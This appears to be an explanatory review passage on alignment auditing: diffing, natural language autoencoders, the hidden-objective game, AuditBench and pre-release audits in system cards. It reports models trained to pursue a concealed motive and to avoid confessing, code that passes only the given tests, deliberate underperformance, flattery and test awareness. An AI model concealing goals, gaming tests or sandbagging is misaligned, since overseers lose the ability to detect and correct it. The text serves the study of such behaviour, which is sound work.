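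For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. The claim had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). Comparing the model with its base model revealed this behaviour, which a list of typical behaviours would probably omit because it is so rare. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

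Both methods missed the planted behaviour in another model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could reveal this assumption, and even those rarely did. Kempf and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only outputs can find a difference that doesn't appear in them. An auditor can choose more suitable prompts, but that requires some idea of what to look for.

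### A hidden motive behind many habits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had one group train a model with a hidden motive and teams of other researchers try to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training worked for a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, which score replies during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

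Most of these habits appear only in a narrow setting, such as recipes or code in a certain programming language, so none is typical of the model's replies in general. They all arise because the model does whatever it has learned that reward models score highly, so an auditor who finds chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom of that broader tendency.

Three of the four human teams discovered the motive. People can't play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the game to agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used the game while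 developing the agents, so they may win less often with other models.

In those experiments, an SAE helped only if it had been trained on the same data as the target model. An SAE trained without the invented documents did not lead the agents to the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE that helped was essentially an elaborate way to search for incriminating training data.

Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The text has to include whatever helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is unusual, so the explanation is characteristic rather than discriminative. Agents with this tool could find the motive even without the training data. In a typical successful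 audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations of its activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

The results depended on what else the agents could use:

- Without training data, the autoencoder made success possible, and an SAE trained on general text did not help.
- With only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.
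- With all the training data, the autoencoder improved the success rate, and the SAE again did not.

Agents with only the first-stage data did better than agents with all the data. Those with all the data seemed to expect the problem to come from the later stages, so they searched mainly there, without success.

The autoencoder did not significantly increase how many individual biases the agents found. Diffing may be better at finding them. Kocher and colleagues applied their method to an open copy of the game, built on Meta's Llama 3.3, and found words related to about a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Most of the top words were forms of "AI", the general subject of the biases. When they used Spanish or multilingual texts instead of English, words for colours appeared, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish replies.

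These matches are easier to see when you already know the answers. "Chocolate" would probably prompt an auditor to ask for recipes, but "math" and "Tech" also count as matches, and such general words could fit many lists of biases. The words also identify only the subject of a habit, so an auditor couldn't tell from "Kotlin" that the model avoids a certain kind of variable in Kotlin code.

The target in this game always has a hidden motive, so the game can't measure false alarms. Kocher and colleagues mention another game that could, in which auditors examined two models that deliberately did badly on certain tests and three harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

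### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and invented citations. They planted each behaviour twice, once with example conversations and once with documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, either by teaching them to imitate replies that gave nothing away or by penalising confessions as well. Combining the behaviours with these training methods gives 56 models.

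The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and usually had one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool. Here are the success rates for the default agent and five of the twelve tools, with a rough classification of what each tool collects:

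| Added to ordinary chat | What the agent sees | Kind | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replies to its own questions | | 35.5% |
| Batches of text completions | How the model continues many varied openings | Survey | 58.0% |
| Batches of user turns | What the model writes in the user's place | Survey | 53.2% |
| Batches of prefilled replies | How the model continues replies that the tool has begun | Survey | 51.6% |
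| Petri | The 50 most worrying or bizarre of about 318 test conversations | Contrast with normal behaviour | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Each reply next to one from the model steered towards honesty | Contrast with an altered model | 22.3% |

The surveys did best in AuditBench, but this isn't good evidence that surveys are better in general. When the agent had to write its own openings one by one, completions, user turns and prefilled replies all did slightly worse than ordinary chat. Their advantage came from using another language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. SAE features collected from 50 general prompts are also a survey, and they helped very little. Another kind of steering, which contrasts the model's normal replies with ones pushed towards confession, was among the best of the tools that use the model's internals. None of the tools compared a target with its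 base model, so AuditBench can't show whether diffing would have done better.

The agent's success depended more on how the researchers had trained the target than on which tool the agent had. When they had planted a behaviour with documents, batches of completions revealed it more than 80% of the time, probably because the model continued the openings it was given with text like those documents. The hardest targets were those the researchers had trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. The average success rate on those was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way an unwanted behaviour would arise in a real model.

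Surveys can reveal behaviour that depends on a condition. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because the agent had no reason to claim to work there. When the tool made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for another. The condition appeared in the model's own typical output, as it does in some searches for triggers.

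In another case, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the default agent noticed this in one of 16 runs. The agent noticed it in eight runs with SAE features about regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. With batches of completions, it noticed the scepticism in 15 runs.

But an agent can also see the right evidence and misinterpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE features included one for the format of programming-contest problems, yet agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this, but agents still mistook it for flattery. Honesty steering often produced false evidence by making models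 confess to faults they didn't have.

Stronger agents would probably interpret the evidence better, but the scoring would still not penalise wrong guesses. An agent that guesses wrong nine times gets full credit if its tenth guess is right. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a flaw they had neither planted nor suspected. They surveyed ordinary output by having a language model scan 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for strange behaviour other than the intended kind. In about 20% of the transcripts, the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened because about 11% of the examples used to train the models not to confess had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. The researchers corrected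 the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The survey also raised false alarms, since the other oddities it flagged almost never recurred in some 17,000 new samples.

### Audits before release

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's system cards describe audits that used both surveys and comparisons. For Claude Opus 4, an agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. In trials on models with planted behaviours, this agent had found seven out of ten, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

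The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, includes a form of diffing called logit diff amplification. This method amplifies the difference between two models' scores for the next token and generates text from the amplified scores, so rare behaviours that came from fine-tuning appear more often. Kocher and colleagues point out that if a behaviour involves only slightly higher scores for some very unlikely words, the text may become incoherent before those words appear.

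Natural language autoencoders helped with the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the autoencoders' explanations for earlier parts of the prompt already referred to Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the replies in the original language.

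Such explanations often contain false details about the text the model has just read, so an auditor can't take them literally. Their general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the explanations to form hypotheses and checking these in other ways.

Researchers can sometimes test an explanation by editing it. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change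 of the same kind. This is evidence that the model relied on what the explanation described.

The audits also looked for signs that the model had recognised a test, since it may then behave differently than it would elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary programming work. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its replies. However, on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the explanations referred to a test less often than the model's own words did, probably because 50 points are a small sample of a very long reply.
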